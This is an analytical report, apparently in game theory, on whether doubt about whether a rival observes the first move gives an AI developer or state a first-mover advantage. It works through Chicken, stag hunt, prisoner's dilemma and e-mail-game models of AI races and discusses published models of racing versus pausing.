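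Given Theorem 2, the proof is short. The follower's best reply to *a*₁ is *a*₂, so *a*₂ is the first action to enter 𝓑₂. Suppose the leader expects a follower that can't see its move to play *a*₂. If the follower does see the move, *a*₁ is the leader's best choice by the definition of a Stackelberg action. If the follower doesn't see it, *a*₁ is still the best choice because (*a*₁, *a*₂) is an equilibrium. So *a*₁ is the best choice for every value of *p*, which means nothing else can enter 𝓑₁, and each set has only one member.

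The leader also can't do better than its Stackelberg payoff in any other pure equilibrium of the static game. In every such equilibrium, the follower plays its best reply to the leader's action, so the leader could get the same payoff by choosing that action openly. The Stackelberg action gives the leader the highest payoff it can get by moving openly.

Capra and colleagues describe an older rule, formalised by Weber and colleagues in 2004, that has the same condition. It predicts play when players move in order but nobody sees the moves. One solves the game as if every move were visible, then keeps the solution only if it is also an equilibrium of the game with hidden moves. The rule assumes that players treat hidden moves as visible. Penta and Zuazo-Garin derive the same outcome from rational players and a particular kind of doubt.

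### Why exact common belief is the exception

Common belief that the move is hidden corresponds to zero in the numerical example. The types A2, A4, A6 and so on approach it, and each must adopt standard A. At the limit itself, however, all three standards are possible. If A holds exact common belief, nobody at any level of its hierarchy thinks that anyone expects B to see the move, so the chain has nowhere to start. If someone does think so at the hundredth level, and the beliefs at the levels below are firm enough, A again has only one choice.

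An agreed 10 percent chance of a leak is another exception, for the same reason. Everyone's estimate is below one half, everyone thinks that everyone else's is, and so on. But some types close to this one also agree on 10 percent through the first hundred levels of belief, while at the next level somebody thinks that A expects B to see the move. Only standard A survives for those types.

An open and dense set can be very small, so "open and dense" doesn't mean "almost certain". Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put a small open interval around each, with the first 1/1000 long and each later one half as long as the one before. Together the intervals form an open and dense set, because every number between 0 and 1 has fractions as close to it as we like. Yet their total length is at most 2/1000, so a number picked at random would almost always miss them. The theorem therefore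 doesn't give the probability that two real developers have beliefs of the required kind. It does show that an analyst who predicts standard B or C for a hidden first move is relying on the players' beliefs having an exact form, which no amount of evidence about the first hundred levels could confirm.

### When the Stackelberg outcome is not an equilibrium

The condition in Proposition 3 matters, as Bagwell's game shows. The Stackelberg outcome there is for both firms to play S, which gives A 5, but a hidden A would get 6 by switching to C. The infection argument then works against the leader. A0 plays S because it expects B to see the move. B1 expects S and cuts back by playing S too. A2 thinks it faces B1 and knows that B can't see its move, so it plays C to get 6. B3 expects this and plays C. Every later type in the chain also plays C, and A gets 4, as in the static game.

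Some of the advantage remains, since A still plays S if it thinks a leak is more likely than not. Penta and Zuazo-Garin show a similar result in the early version. In every game that meets their conditions on ties, the Stackelberg outcome is the only one possible if the players' beliefs are close enough to common belief that the follower sees the move.

This seems to conflict with Bagwell's result for noisy reports. Penta and Zuazo-Garin attribute most of the difference to the kind of information, because in their model, as with a leak, the follower never gets a report it could dismiss as a mistake.

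In other games, higher-order doubt can leave the leader worse off than it might have been without such doubt. Suppose we change two entries in the table of three standards. Developer A now gets 6 if it adopts standard B while developer B adopts standard A, perhaps because developer B is then tied to technology that developer A controls. Standard C has also improved, and each developer gets 3 if both adopt it. These payoffs come from another of Penta and Zuazo-Garin's examples, in which either player's action might leak, but here only developer A's might.

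If there is common belief that the move is hidden, developer A has no reason to adopt standard A, because standard B or C is always better for it. Developer B then has no reason to adopt standard A either. That leaves standards B and C, and both developers could settle on C and each get a payoff of 3.

With a distant doubt, the chain starts with A0, which expects B to see the move and so adopts standard A for a payoff of 4. B1 expects this and matches. A2 can exploit B1 by adopting standard B, for a payoff of 6 instead of 4. B3 expects standard B and adopts it. A4 expects B to adopt standard B and can do no better than match, which gives it 2. All later types also adopt standard B. The doubt about whether B saw the move has led to B's favourite outcome, with 4 for B and 2 for A, and ruled out standard C, which A would have preferred.

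A could avoid this by publicly giving up standard A before the game begins. The usual analysis of the static game had already ruled that standard out, so by that analysis A would lose nothing. A's Stackelberg action would then be standard C, since a payoff of 3 is better than 2, and both developers adopting C is an equilibrium. Proposition 3 would therefore apply again, and A would get 3 outside the exceptional cases.

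## Which AI races the result applies to

Doubt about whether the rival sees the first move may help the earlier mover in an AI race, depending on the payoffs and on whether both sides know who moves first. The first three races below use invented payoffs, and the fourth uses Bagwell's. The results come from applying Penta and Zuazo-Garin's conditions to those payoffs, not from any published study of AI.

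In the first three races, each developer either pauses or races, which means training the most capable model it can as fast as it can. Neither developer can change its choice afterwards.

### When both racing is the worst outcome

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A pauses** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. Each developer wants to race if its rival pauses, but would rather pause than have both race. The payoffs might describe two projects that are tolerably safe alone but likely to cause a disaster if each hurries to beat the other.

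Suppose both sides know that A moves first and that only A's choice might be seen. If B sees A's choice, A gets 4 from racing, because B then pauses, and 1 from pausing, because B then races. A racing and B pausing is also an equilibrium of the static game, so the condition for a first-mover advantage holds. Outside the exceptional belief hierarchies, A races and B pauses, even if B did not see A's choice.

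The worse the disaster when both developers race, the more confident A must be that B will pause for this result to hold. With the payoffs in the table, if B has seen nothing, it pauses when it thinks A is more likely than not to race. If A expects to go unseen, it races when it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. If both racing gave each developer −10 instead of 0, B would pause at anything above a 1/12 chance that A was racing, but A would race only if it was more than 11/12 sure that B, which it can't observe, would pause. The theorem still favours A in this case.

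A loses its advantage when the doubt is two-sided, meaning that each developer's choice might leak to the other. Each developer then has a type that races because it expects the other to see this and give way. Each also has a type that is sure to pause, because pausing is the best reply to a rival that races. The theorem then rules out none of the four outcomes. For example, both developers race if each wrongly thinks the other has seen its move.

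They can also collide without anybody being wrong. Suppose both agree on these odds:

- a 25 percent chance that A moves first and B sees it;
- a 25 percent chance that B moves first and A sees it;
- a 50 percent chance that neither sees the other's move.

A developer that has seen nothing can rule out the case in which it would have seen its rival's move, which leaves a one in three chance that its own move will be seen. Racing scores 3 points more than pausing if the rival sees it, and at most 1 point less if the rival doesn't. The developer therefore races whenever the chance of being seen is above one quarter, whatever it expects a rival that doesn't see its move to do. Both developers reason this way, so both race whenever neither sees the other, which is half the time. If the payoff for both racing were −10, the chance of being seen would have to exceed 11/14 for the same reasoning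 to hold.

Two-sided doubt narrows the possibilities in some other games. Proposition 2 of Penta and Zuazo-Garin covers games that meet their conditions on ties and in which both players strictly prefer every equilibrium to every other outcome and are indifferent among the other outcomes. On an open and dense set of types, each player that has seen nothing then chooses its part of one of the two Stackelberg outcomes (one for each possible leader). In the game with three standards, this rules out standard C, but A could still adopt standard A while B adopts standard B, which leaves both with nothing. Chicken doesn't meet these conditions because the developers care a great deal whether both race or both pause.

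### Who both sides think moved first

Developers seldom publish the date they commit to a large project. If developer A commits in March, it may not know whether developer B committed in February, and B may think that A has already heard about B's project. A gets the first-mover advantage in Chicken only if it moves first and both sides take it for granted that A can't have seen B's choice.

The doubt could become one-sided if the date of a decision is public but the decision itself is secret. Penta and Zuazo-Garin describe a commonly known order of moves as perhaps the simplest way to make it so. But the choice between racing and pausing rarely has a suitable date. A developer that announces the start of a training run reveals that it is racing, while one that pauses has no start to announce. An annual budget is a better candidate. If everyone knows that A's board sets its computing budget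 in March and B's board does so in June, each developer knows the order without knowing what the other decided. Each board must also be unable to reopen its decision, which outsiders may find hard to believe.

The doubt is also one-sided if both players accept that only one of them has committed to ignoring the other's choice. A developer could stop collecting intelligence on its rival, but it would struggle to prove this, because the rival might reasonably suspect that the developer's staff still learn about its moves from the news.

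A difference in secrecy between the two sides might have the same effect. Suppose two countries are playing Chicken, and everyone knows that country A can't see into country B's programme. But country A's press and courts might reveal what country A is doing. If country A can't revise its choice afterwards, the theorem implies that it has the advantage, even though it is the country with the leaks. Country B's success at secrecy and spying makes it the follower. It would do better if country A's spies had some chance of success and everybody knew it.

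### When both prefer a joint pause

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A pauses** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing, but both prefer the joint pause.

A leader that expects to be seen gets 4 from pausing, because its rival will pause too, and only 2 from racing. This is true whichever developer leads, so the two Stackelberg outcomes coincide. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove (Proposition 1) that in any game where they coincide and certain conditions on ties are met, the shared Stackelberg outcome is the only possible one for an open and dense set of types. This holds under two-sided doubt, so the developers don't need to know who moved first. Both get 4, and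 neither gains an advantage over the other.

A chain of beliefs can start only with a pause, because a developer that thinks its rival will see and match its choice has no reason to race. The chain also needs fairly firm beliefs, because with these payoffs a developer that expects to go unseen pauses only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause. Both developers could still race if they agree that there is a small chance of being seen and have no doubts about each other's beliefs.

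Proposition 1 also covers some games of pure conflict. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If such a game has a pure equilibrium, the two Stackelberg outcomes coincide, and each player chooses the action with the best worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this cautious choice for a player whose plan might leak. Penta and Zuazo-Garin extend the argument to players who are sure their plans won't leak but have higher-order doubts, such as whether their rival is sure of this too. If two states saw AI as this kind of contest, neither would gain from going first.

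### When racing is always better

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A pauses** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause to both racing. If A leads, the follower races whether it sees A pause or race, so A gets 0 from pausing openly and 1 from racing openly. Every type of both developers races, including types with common belief that all moves are hidden.

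Proposition 1 also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race in either Stackelberg outcome. It therefore selects the joint pause in a stag hunt and the joint race in a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about observation can't produce a joint pause when the follower has no reason to reward restraint. Being seen would matter if B could commit in advance to pausing whenever it saw A pause, but that would be a different game.

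### When a commitment works only if seen

Some commitments help the leader only by changing what the follower does. Bagwell's payoffs can represent a developer deciding whether to build far more capacity than it needs, in the hope that its rival will cut back.

| | B cuts back | B builds moderately |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds a huge data centre** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A builds moderately** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

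As before, A gains 1 point from building the huge data centre if B sees it and loses 1 point if B doesn't, whatever B then does. A therefore builds it only if A thinks B is more likely than not to see it.

This calculation doesn't depend on what A expects B to do when B can't see A's move, or on A's beliefs about B's beliefs. In Chicken, an A that is certain it won't be seen can still race because it expects B to give way anyway. Here, such an A always builds moderately. Actual monitoring therefore matters, and a developer that wants to deter a rival this way should want permits, satellite photographs and press reports to reveal what it is building. The more A would lose by committing unseen, the more likely it must think it is to be seen. If A would lose 3 points when unseen and still gain 1 when seen, it would need to believe it had more than a 3/4 chance of being seen.

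In an inspection game, it is better to move second. Suppose a developer that has promised to stop large training runs secretly carries one out at one of two data centres, and an inspector has time to visit only one. The developer gets 1 if the inspector goes to the wrong site. It loses 2 if caught at the larger site and 1 if caught at the smaller, and the inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these. If the inspector can see where the run is, the best the developer can do is use the smaller site and lose 1. If neither can see the other's choice, the developer can hold its average loss to 0.2 by using the larger site two times out of five, so it does better with secrecy than with commitment. The game's Stackelberg outcome isn't an equilibrium, so the theorem gives the developer no first-mover advantage.

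### Which game AI rivals are playing

Researchers disagree about which of these games an AI race resembles, perhaps partly because they treat AI competition as a single game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, classifies capability races as the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken, the adoption of safe practices as the stag hunt, and standard-setting as games that include the Battle of the Sexes. Under this classification, a hidden first move could help a developer win a contest over standards but not one over capabilities.

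Those who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma argue that a rival will press ahead whatever one does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of this argument to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because a few months' lead could prove permanent. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. Ash says there is no way to retaliate if a rival builds it in secret and keeps it under control.

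Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the answer depend on the size of the danger. In their model for the research organisation RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets there first. Coming first is worth *V*₁ and coming second *V*₂. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating when the rival doesn't therefore brings an expected gain of

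*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂).

If either country accelerates, both lose *c* from the added risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is greater than *c*, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if *g* is smaller. For example, if *V*₁ is 10, *V*₂ is 2 and *x* is 1/4, then *g* is 2, so it is stable for both countries to keep the baseline pace if *c* is greater than 2.

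Abraham and colleagues list moves at different times among the complications they leave out. The results above suggest that this omission matters less than it seems in their two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, timing changes nothing. In the coordination game, a first mover that expects to be seen chooses the baseline pace, and Proposition 1 extends that choice to nearby types that don't expect to be seen. They also leave out the possibility that a laggard benefits from the leader's work, which could matter more because a developer that could easily copy its rival's methods might prefer to go second.

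Others think the danger is already large enough to make the race a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risks of great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. States that put survival first should then prefer to cooperate.

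*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when the race is a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Let *V* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the probability that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is above *V*/(*V* + *D*). Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if *D* equals *V*, 10 percent if *D* is nine times *V*, and 1 percent if *D* is 99 times *V*. The formula doesn't include the loss from a rival winning, so the fear that a rival will secretly win can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

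That fear does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. In the post's payoffs, losing is as bad as winning is good, so pausing makes sense for a side only if it believes its rival has at least a (1 − *q*)*V*/(*qD*) chance of pausing too. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the required chance is 44 percent when the risk of disaster is 20 percent, and 90 percent when the risk is 11 percent, just past the threshold. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the required chance at 20 percent risk would rise from 44 to 62 percent. An agreement can therefore be possible in principle but too fragile for either side to rely on.

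The most detailed conditions come from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review. They argue that it could be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Two states each choose once, at the same time, between racing and pausing. The model has these ingredients:

- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*.
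- *K* is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states pay it.
- *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster. They set it at 0.85, citing surveys of AI researchers. A pausing winner always avoids disaster.
- σ measures uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or a decision to race improves a state's chance of winning.

Write π for a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and β for (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

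*K* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] · (1 − e^(−β)) · (1 − π) − 1.

If its rival races, it prefers to pause when

*K* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] · (e^β − 1) · (1 − π) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states, using the settings that Roussel and colleagues chose for their graphs.

| *W* and σ | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both always prefer to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | *K* below 1.6 | *K* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *K* above 8.9 |
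| 1 and 0.2 | *K* below 0.8 | *K* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *K* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | *K* below 0.8 | *K* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *K* above 5.9 |

They call the stag hunt "Trust" and the case where both states always prefer to pause "Safe Harmony". The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a wider class, "Preemption", in which the only stable outcome is a race. A fourth possibility, "Subversion", arises only when one state is clearly ahead. If the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, then for any *K* between about 1.4 and 3.6 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Each does so whatever the other chooses, so uncertainty about whether they can see each other's moves makes no difference.

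The model favors a moratorium by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still wins and collects the full prize with no risk of disaster. This is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban. Describing σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also doesn't fit the equations, in which somebody always wins. A higher σ encourages a pause because cutting corners then adds less to a state's lead. The conclusion that a state may gain by pausing when disaster is severe enough doesn't depend on either point, but the exact thresholds do.

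Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' perception of *K* has been rising, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but the model depends on how *K* compares with the value of winning, and a government can found a safety institute and still prefer to race.

Chicken, the only race above in which a hidden first move would help the first mover, does not appear in these models. Joining a race that has already begun adds nothing to the risk of disaster in the blog post and the RAND report, and only a little in the model of Roussel and colleagues. In their model, with equal states, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first state to race raises the chance of disaster from 0 to about 12 percent, and the second raises it to 15 percent. Their formulas give Chicken between equal states only if σ is above about 0.92, far from the values they use.

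A small change to the RAND model shows what is at stake. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Suppose the first country to accelerate still adds a cost *c*, and the second adds a further cost *d*. Each country gains *g* by accelerating, whatever its rival does, but it adds *c* if its rival is at the baseline pace and *d* if its rival is already accelerating. This gives four cases:

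| | *g* is above *d* | *g* is below *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ***g* is above *c*** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| ***g* is below *c*** | Stag hunt | Neither accelerates |

When *g* is 2, the race is a stag hunt if the first racer adds 3 to the danger and the second adds nothing, and Chicken if the first adds 1 and the second adds 3. The race is therefore more likely to be a stag hunt if most of the danger comes from anyone building the technology at all, and more likely to be Chicken if most of it comes from rivalry itself, for instance because a close competitor makes a developer skip safety tests it would otherwise run. If the prize for winning is large enough, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in either case.

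Both sides may also prefer a joint race to a joint pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs, known as Deadlock, for each round of its game. Each player gets 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so joint safety is better once the risk of ruin is above about 13 percent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative risk could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh model a race between firms over time and find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high.

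The theorem assumes that the players have common knowledge of the payoffs, so the disagreement over payoffs makes it harder to apply. Penta and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge that doubt about payoffs can enlarge the set of robust predictions. In the stag hunt, suppose that somewhere in the developers' beliefs about each other's beliefs is the belief that one of them would race whatever its rival did. That belief can start its own chain of reasoning, because the best reply to a rival that races is to race. Two developers that both want a joint pause, and both know that they do, could then race because of a doubt about what one of them wants, even if that doubt arises only at a high level of belief.

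## How much the result depends on the kind of doubt

Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem shows that the earlier mover has the advantage on an open and dense set of belief hierarchies, provided that the only doubt is whether the follower sees the move. Someone could accept the proof and still doubt that the theorem applies to real rivals, because an open and dense set may contain few of the beliefs they hold, and they are unsure about much besides who has seen what.

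### Which beliefs count as close

Whether a set of types is dense depends on which types count as close. Penta and Zuazo-Garin use the *product topology*, which compares beliefs level by level, starting from the lowest.

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, defend this choice by imagining a researcher who can observe the players' beliefs only up to some finite level, and with some error. If the true type belongs to an open set of types, a precise enough observation will show that it does. The researcher can never rule out that the true type belongs to a dense set. "Generic" therefore describes what an outsider could find out about two developers. Weinstein and Yildiz also warn that topological and probabilistic ideas of "most" can differ widely.

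One could instead call two types close only if they behave alike. *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) defines such a measure. For each action in each game, the measure is the smallest loss players must be willing to tolerate for the action to count as rationalisable for a given type. Two types are close in the paper's *strategic topology* if this tolerance is nearly the same for both in every game.

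In one example, two players can each choose to invest. Both gain 1 if they both invest in good conditions, and a player who invests in any other case loses 2. When good conditions are common knowledge, investing is rationalisable even for players who accept only the best response to their beliefs. If the players share only a finite number of levels of knowledge, however large, investing can remain ruled out even for players who accept any action with an expected payoff within half a point of the best. The tolerance needed to make investing rationalisable doesn't shrink towards zero as levels are added, so in strategic terms these players never come close to having common knowledge.

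The same test separates A10 and A100 from an A with common belief that its move is hidden. In the game with three standards, an A with that common belief can adopt standard B even if the developers tolerate no losses, because it may expect B to do the same. A10 can adopt standard B only if the developers tolerate a loss of 2 points, and A100 needs the same tolerance.

Dekel and colleagues point out that, under the strategic topology, there are open sets of types with several rationalisable actions, so a single outcome is no longer generic. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes their topology as the minimum restriction on nearby beliefs that keeps rationalisable behaviour continuous. This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a statement about nearly all rivals, but it is less useful for predicting what two particular rivals will do. Dekel and colleagues had no description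 of their topology in terms of beliefs, so an observer can't learn from it what to look for, and one who can check only ten levels still can't tell A10 from the A with common belief.

### A small risk that everyone accepts

An older way of relaxing common belief comes from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in 1989. Players have *common p-belief* that the move is hidden if everyone assigns at least probability *p* to its being hidden, everyone assigns at least probability *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, Monderer and Samet showed that an equilibrium remains an approximate equilibrium when *p* is high enough.

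The agreed 10 percent chance of a leak is a case of common 0.9-belief, and it left all three standards possible because 0.9 is above the 3/4 cut-off. Two developers could each have a security team reach this estimate, publish it and believe each other, and A would then gain nothing by going first. Weinstein and Yildiz note that checking for common *p*-belief requires knowing the entire hierarchy of beliefs.

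### Messages that can go missing

In the simplest version of the infection argument, at least one developer is mistaken about the other. Economists usually prefer models with a common prior, in which players' beliefs differ only because they receive different information. A sceptic might suspect that the leader's advantage disappears without such mistakes.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game shows how higher-order doubt can arise without any mistakes. Two players' computers automatically acknowledge each other's messages until a message gets lost. After many messages, both players know the important fact, know that they both know it, and so on for many levels, but they still don't have common knowledge of it.

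We can build a version for the two-standards game, which gives each developer a payoff of 4 if both adopt its own standard, 2 if both adopt its rival's, and 0 if they choose different standards. The calculation below is new to this report. Before A commits, B has a working source inside A with probability *q*, in which case B will see A's move. If the source has failed, B's computer sends A a notice that the move will go unseen. A's computer sends a confirmation, B's replies with another notice, and the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each notice is lost with probability *e* and each confirmation with probability *d*. Both developers know *q*, *e* and *d*. A real B probably wouldn't announce that its spying had failed, but this set-up makes each developer's beliefs correct given the messages it has received.

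The types correspond to those in the earlier chain. For standard A to be its only choice, each type must be confident enough about where the exchange stopped.

| Type | What it has received | What it must think likely | Probability it gives this | Must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | No notice | B will see its move | *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*) | 1/2 |
| B1 | No confirmation | Its notice went missing, so it faces A0 | *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*d*) | 2/3 |
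| A2 | One notice | Its confirmation went missing, so it faces B1 | *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*) | 1/3 |

To see where the second probability comes from, consider a B that has sent a notice and heard nothing back. Either the notice was lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*d*. A2 reasons in the same way about its confirmation and B's next notice. Every later type of B repeats B1's calculation, and every later type of A repeats A2's. The chain therefore reaches everyone if three conditions hold:

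- *q* > (1 − *q*)*e*
- *e* > 2*d*(1 − *e*)
- *e* < 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

If 1 percent of notices and 1 percent of confirmations are lost, B1 puts only a 50.3 percent probability on facing A0. It needs more than two-thirds, so the chain breaks at the first link. If *q* is above about 1 percent, A0 still has to adopt standard A, but all the other types can adopt standard B if they expect one another to. Equal loss rates break the chain here unless more than half of messages are lost.

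Suppose notices go missing twice as often, with *e* at 2 percent and *d* still at 1 percent. B1 is then 67.1 percent sure that it faces A0, and A2 is 33.6 percent sure that it faces B1. Both probabilities are just above the required thresholds. If *q* is also 2 percent, A0 is 50.5 percent sure that B will see its move. Every type of A and every B that can't see the move must then adopt standard A. This happens even though both sides initially thought there was a 98 percent chance that A's move would be hidden, and even though, when it is hidden, about 65 messages get through on average before one is lost. A common prior is therefore compatible with the leader's advantage.

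But when messages are reliable, this works only for a narrow range of loss rates. If confirmations are lost 1 percent of the time, the loss rate for notices has to be between 1.96 and 2.02 percent. B isn't confident enough below that range, and A isn't confident enough above it. If notices are lost 5 percent of the time, for example, A2 is only 17 percent sure that it faces B1. The range is wider when messages are less reliable, so if confirmations are lost a quarter of the time, any loss rate for notices between one-third and two-thirds works. As both loss rates approach zero, the range narrows until notices must be lost exactly twice as often as confirmations.

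### When a common prior helps the leader

The ratio of two comes from the payoffs. B needs odds of at least 2 to 1 that A will adopt standard A, while A needs odds of only 1 to 2 that B will. With small loss rates, notices must therefore go missing more than twice as often as confirmations to meet B's requirement, but less than twice as often to meet A's. Both conditions can hold only because of the small corrections for messages that do arrive.

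Risk dominance, a concept from game theory, decides this contest. In a game like this one, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if the product of the two players' losses from abandoning it alone is greater than the same product for the other equilibrium. Here the products tie, at 4 × 2 for standard A and 2 × 4 for standard B. Suppose B's payoff from sharing standard A rose from 2 to 3, making standard A risk-dominant. B would then need odds of only 4 to 3, and any ratio of loss rates between 4/3 and 2 would work, however low those rates are.

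If the same payoff fell to 1, standard B would be risk-dominant and B would need odds of 4 to 1. No pair of small loss rates would then satisfy both developers. Even if the rates could change from one message to the next, the chain would reach every type only if *q* were above 2/7. B has to think each break in the exchange more than four times as likely as the next one, and A needs the break after that to be less than twice as likely as the one before it. The probabilities therefore fall by more than half with every two messages, and the total probability that B doesn't see the move is less than 2.5*q*. Since this total and *q* must sum to 1, *q* has to exceed 2/7.

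Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris studied this kind of limit in 1997 for doubts about payoffs. They called an equilibrium robust if every common-prior model that initially gives the original payoffs a high enough probability has an equilibrium in which most types play as before. Weinstein and Yildiz use two e-mail games to show how their own approach differs. In both games, the original payoffs give each player 2/5 if both attack, a loss of 3/5 for attacking alone, and 0 for holding back. In one game there is initially an even chance that attacking is always worse than holding back, and every type holds back. In the other there is initially an even chance that attacking is always better, and every type attacks. Both games contain types who know the original payoffs apply, know that the other player knows this, and so on through any given number of levels.

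Holding back is risk-dominant in this example, and one can get the same result from a model in which the other payoffs were very unlikely from the start, but one can't do this for attacking. Something similar seems to hold for hidden first moves. If the developers share a prior that makes a leak unlikely, higher-order doubt can reliably produce A's preferred outcome only when the static payoffs already favour it. A's success would then depend on those payoffs as well as on its timing. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem has no such condition, because it concerns how close the players' beliefs are now and doesn't limit how unlikely those beliefs were beforehand.

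Which approach fits depends on whether the prior describes anything real. Weinstein and Yildiz distinguish situations that had an earlier stage with known odds from those in which each side simply has its beliefs and the prior is just a convenient way to write them down. They also show that an analyst can learn a lot in the first kind of situation. If an analyst starts by giving equal probability to common knowledge and to an e-mail game in which half of all messages vanish, the chance that ten messages all get through in the e-mail game is about one in a thousand. If the players agree through ten levels, the analyst can therefore be roughly 99.9 percent sure of common knowledge and can mostly ignore the distant doubts.

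Rival AI developers look more like the second kind of case. There is no agreed record of how often one company learns of another's strategic decisions, let alone of how often companies misjudge what their rivals know. But this also means nobody has evidence for the particular beliefs that would help the leader.

### Doubt about what the rival wants

Weinstein and Yildiz's main theorem seriously challenges any prediction about hidden moves. They assume that doubt about payoffs is *rich*, meaning that every action is the best choice in some conceivable state of affairs, whatever the others do. They then show that any action rationalisable for a finite type is the *only* rationalisable action for some types arbitrarily close to that type. So a prediction still holds after small changes in beliefs only if it was true of every rationalisable action to begin with.

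In the standards game, as in the stag hunt, this kind of doubt can start its own chain. Suppose developer B might have signed a secret contract to use standard B. If A believes this, it adopts standard B. If B has signed nothing but thinks A believes it has, B adopts standard B too. The chain can continue until both developers know there is no contract, know that the other knows this, and so on for a hundred levels, but still have to adopt standard B. A possible contract for standard C would have the same effect for C. Once both kinds of doubt are allowed, a chain leads to every standard, and A's earlier move no longer determines which one they adopt.

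Penta and Zuazo-Garin accept this. They write that with payoff doubt this rich, their robust predictions near common belief would be the same as Weinstein and Yildiz's, and they advise caution about treating their method as robust in every respect. But they argue that such doubt is often implausible. Suppose the table shows money, and each developer is unsure how much an additional dollar matters to its rival but takes for granted that the rival prefers more money to less. Standard A is then still A's best choice if B is watching, and matching is still B's best reply. No new chain can start, because that would require a developer that preferred less money to more.

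The reply is a better defense of the list of possible outcomes than of the argument's strength. If both developers valued money by its square root, B would need to be 59 percent sure of its rival instead of 67 percent, and A would need to be 41 percent sure instead of 33 percent. Only A's threshold could still start a chain, but uncertainty about the developers' attitudes toward money would make it harder to know whether each step held.

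The assumption that rivals know how each of them ranks the outcomes suits some contests better than others. Two companies choosing a technical standard probably agree on which outcomes earn each of them more, as long as neither has a secret contract. In a choice between racing and pausing, each payoff combines profit, military power and the danger of a catastrophe, and there is no reason to think rivals agree on how another government or company ranks the results. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, for instance, a rival that isn't sure whether a country's expected gain from speed exceeds the added risk has exactly the doubt that Penta and Zuazo-Garin need to exclude.

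Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, called the richness condition unnecessarily demanding in many settings. But Penta and Zuazo-Garin point out that the paper also gives weaker conditions that can lead to the same negative result, so ruling out a few far-fetched motives may not be enough to avoid it.

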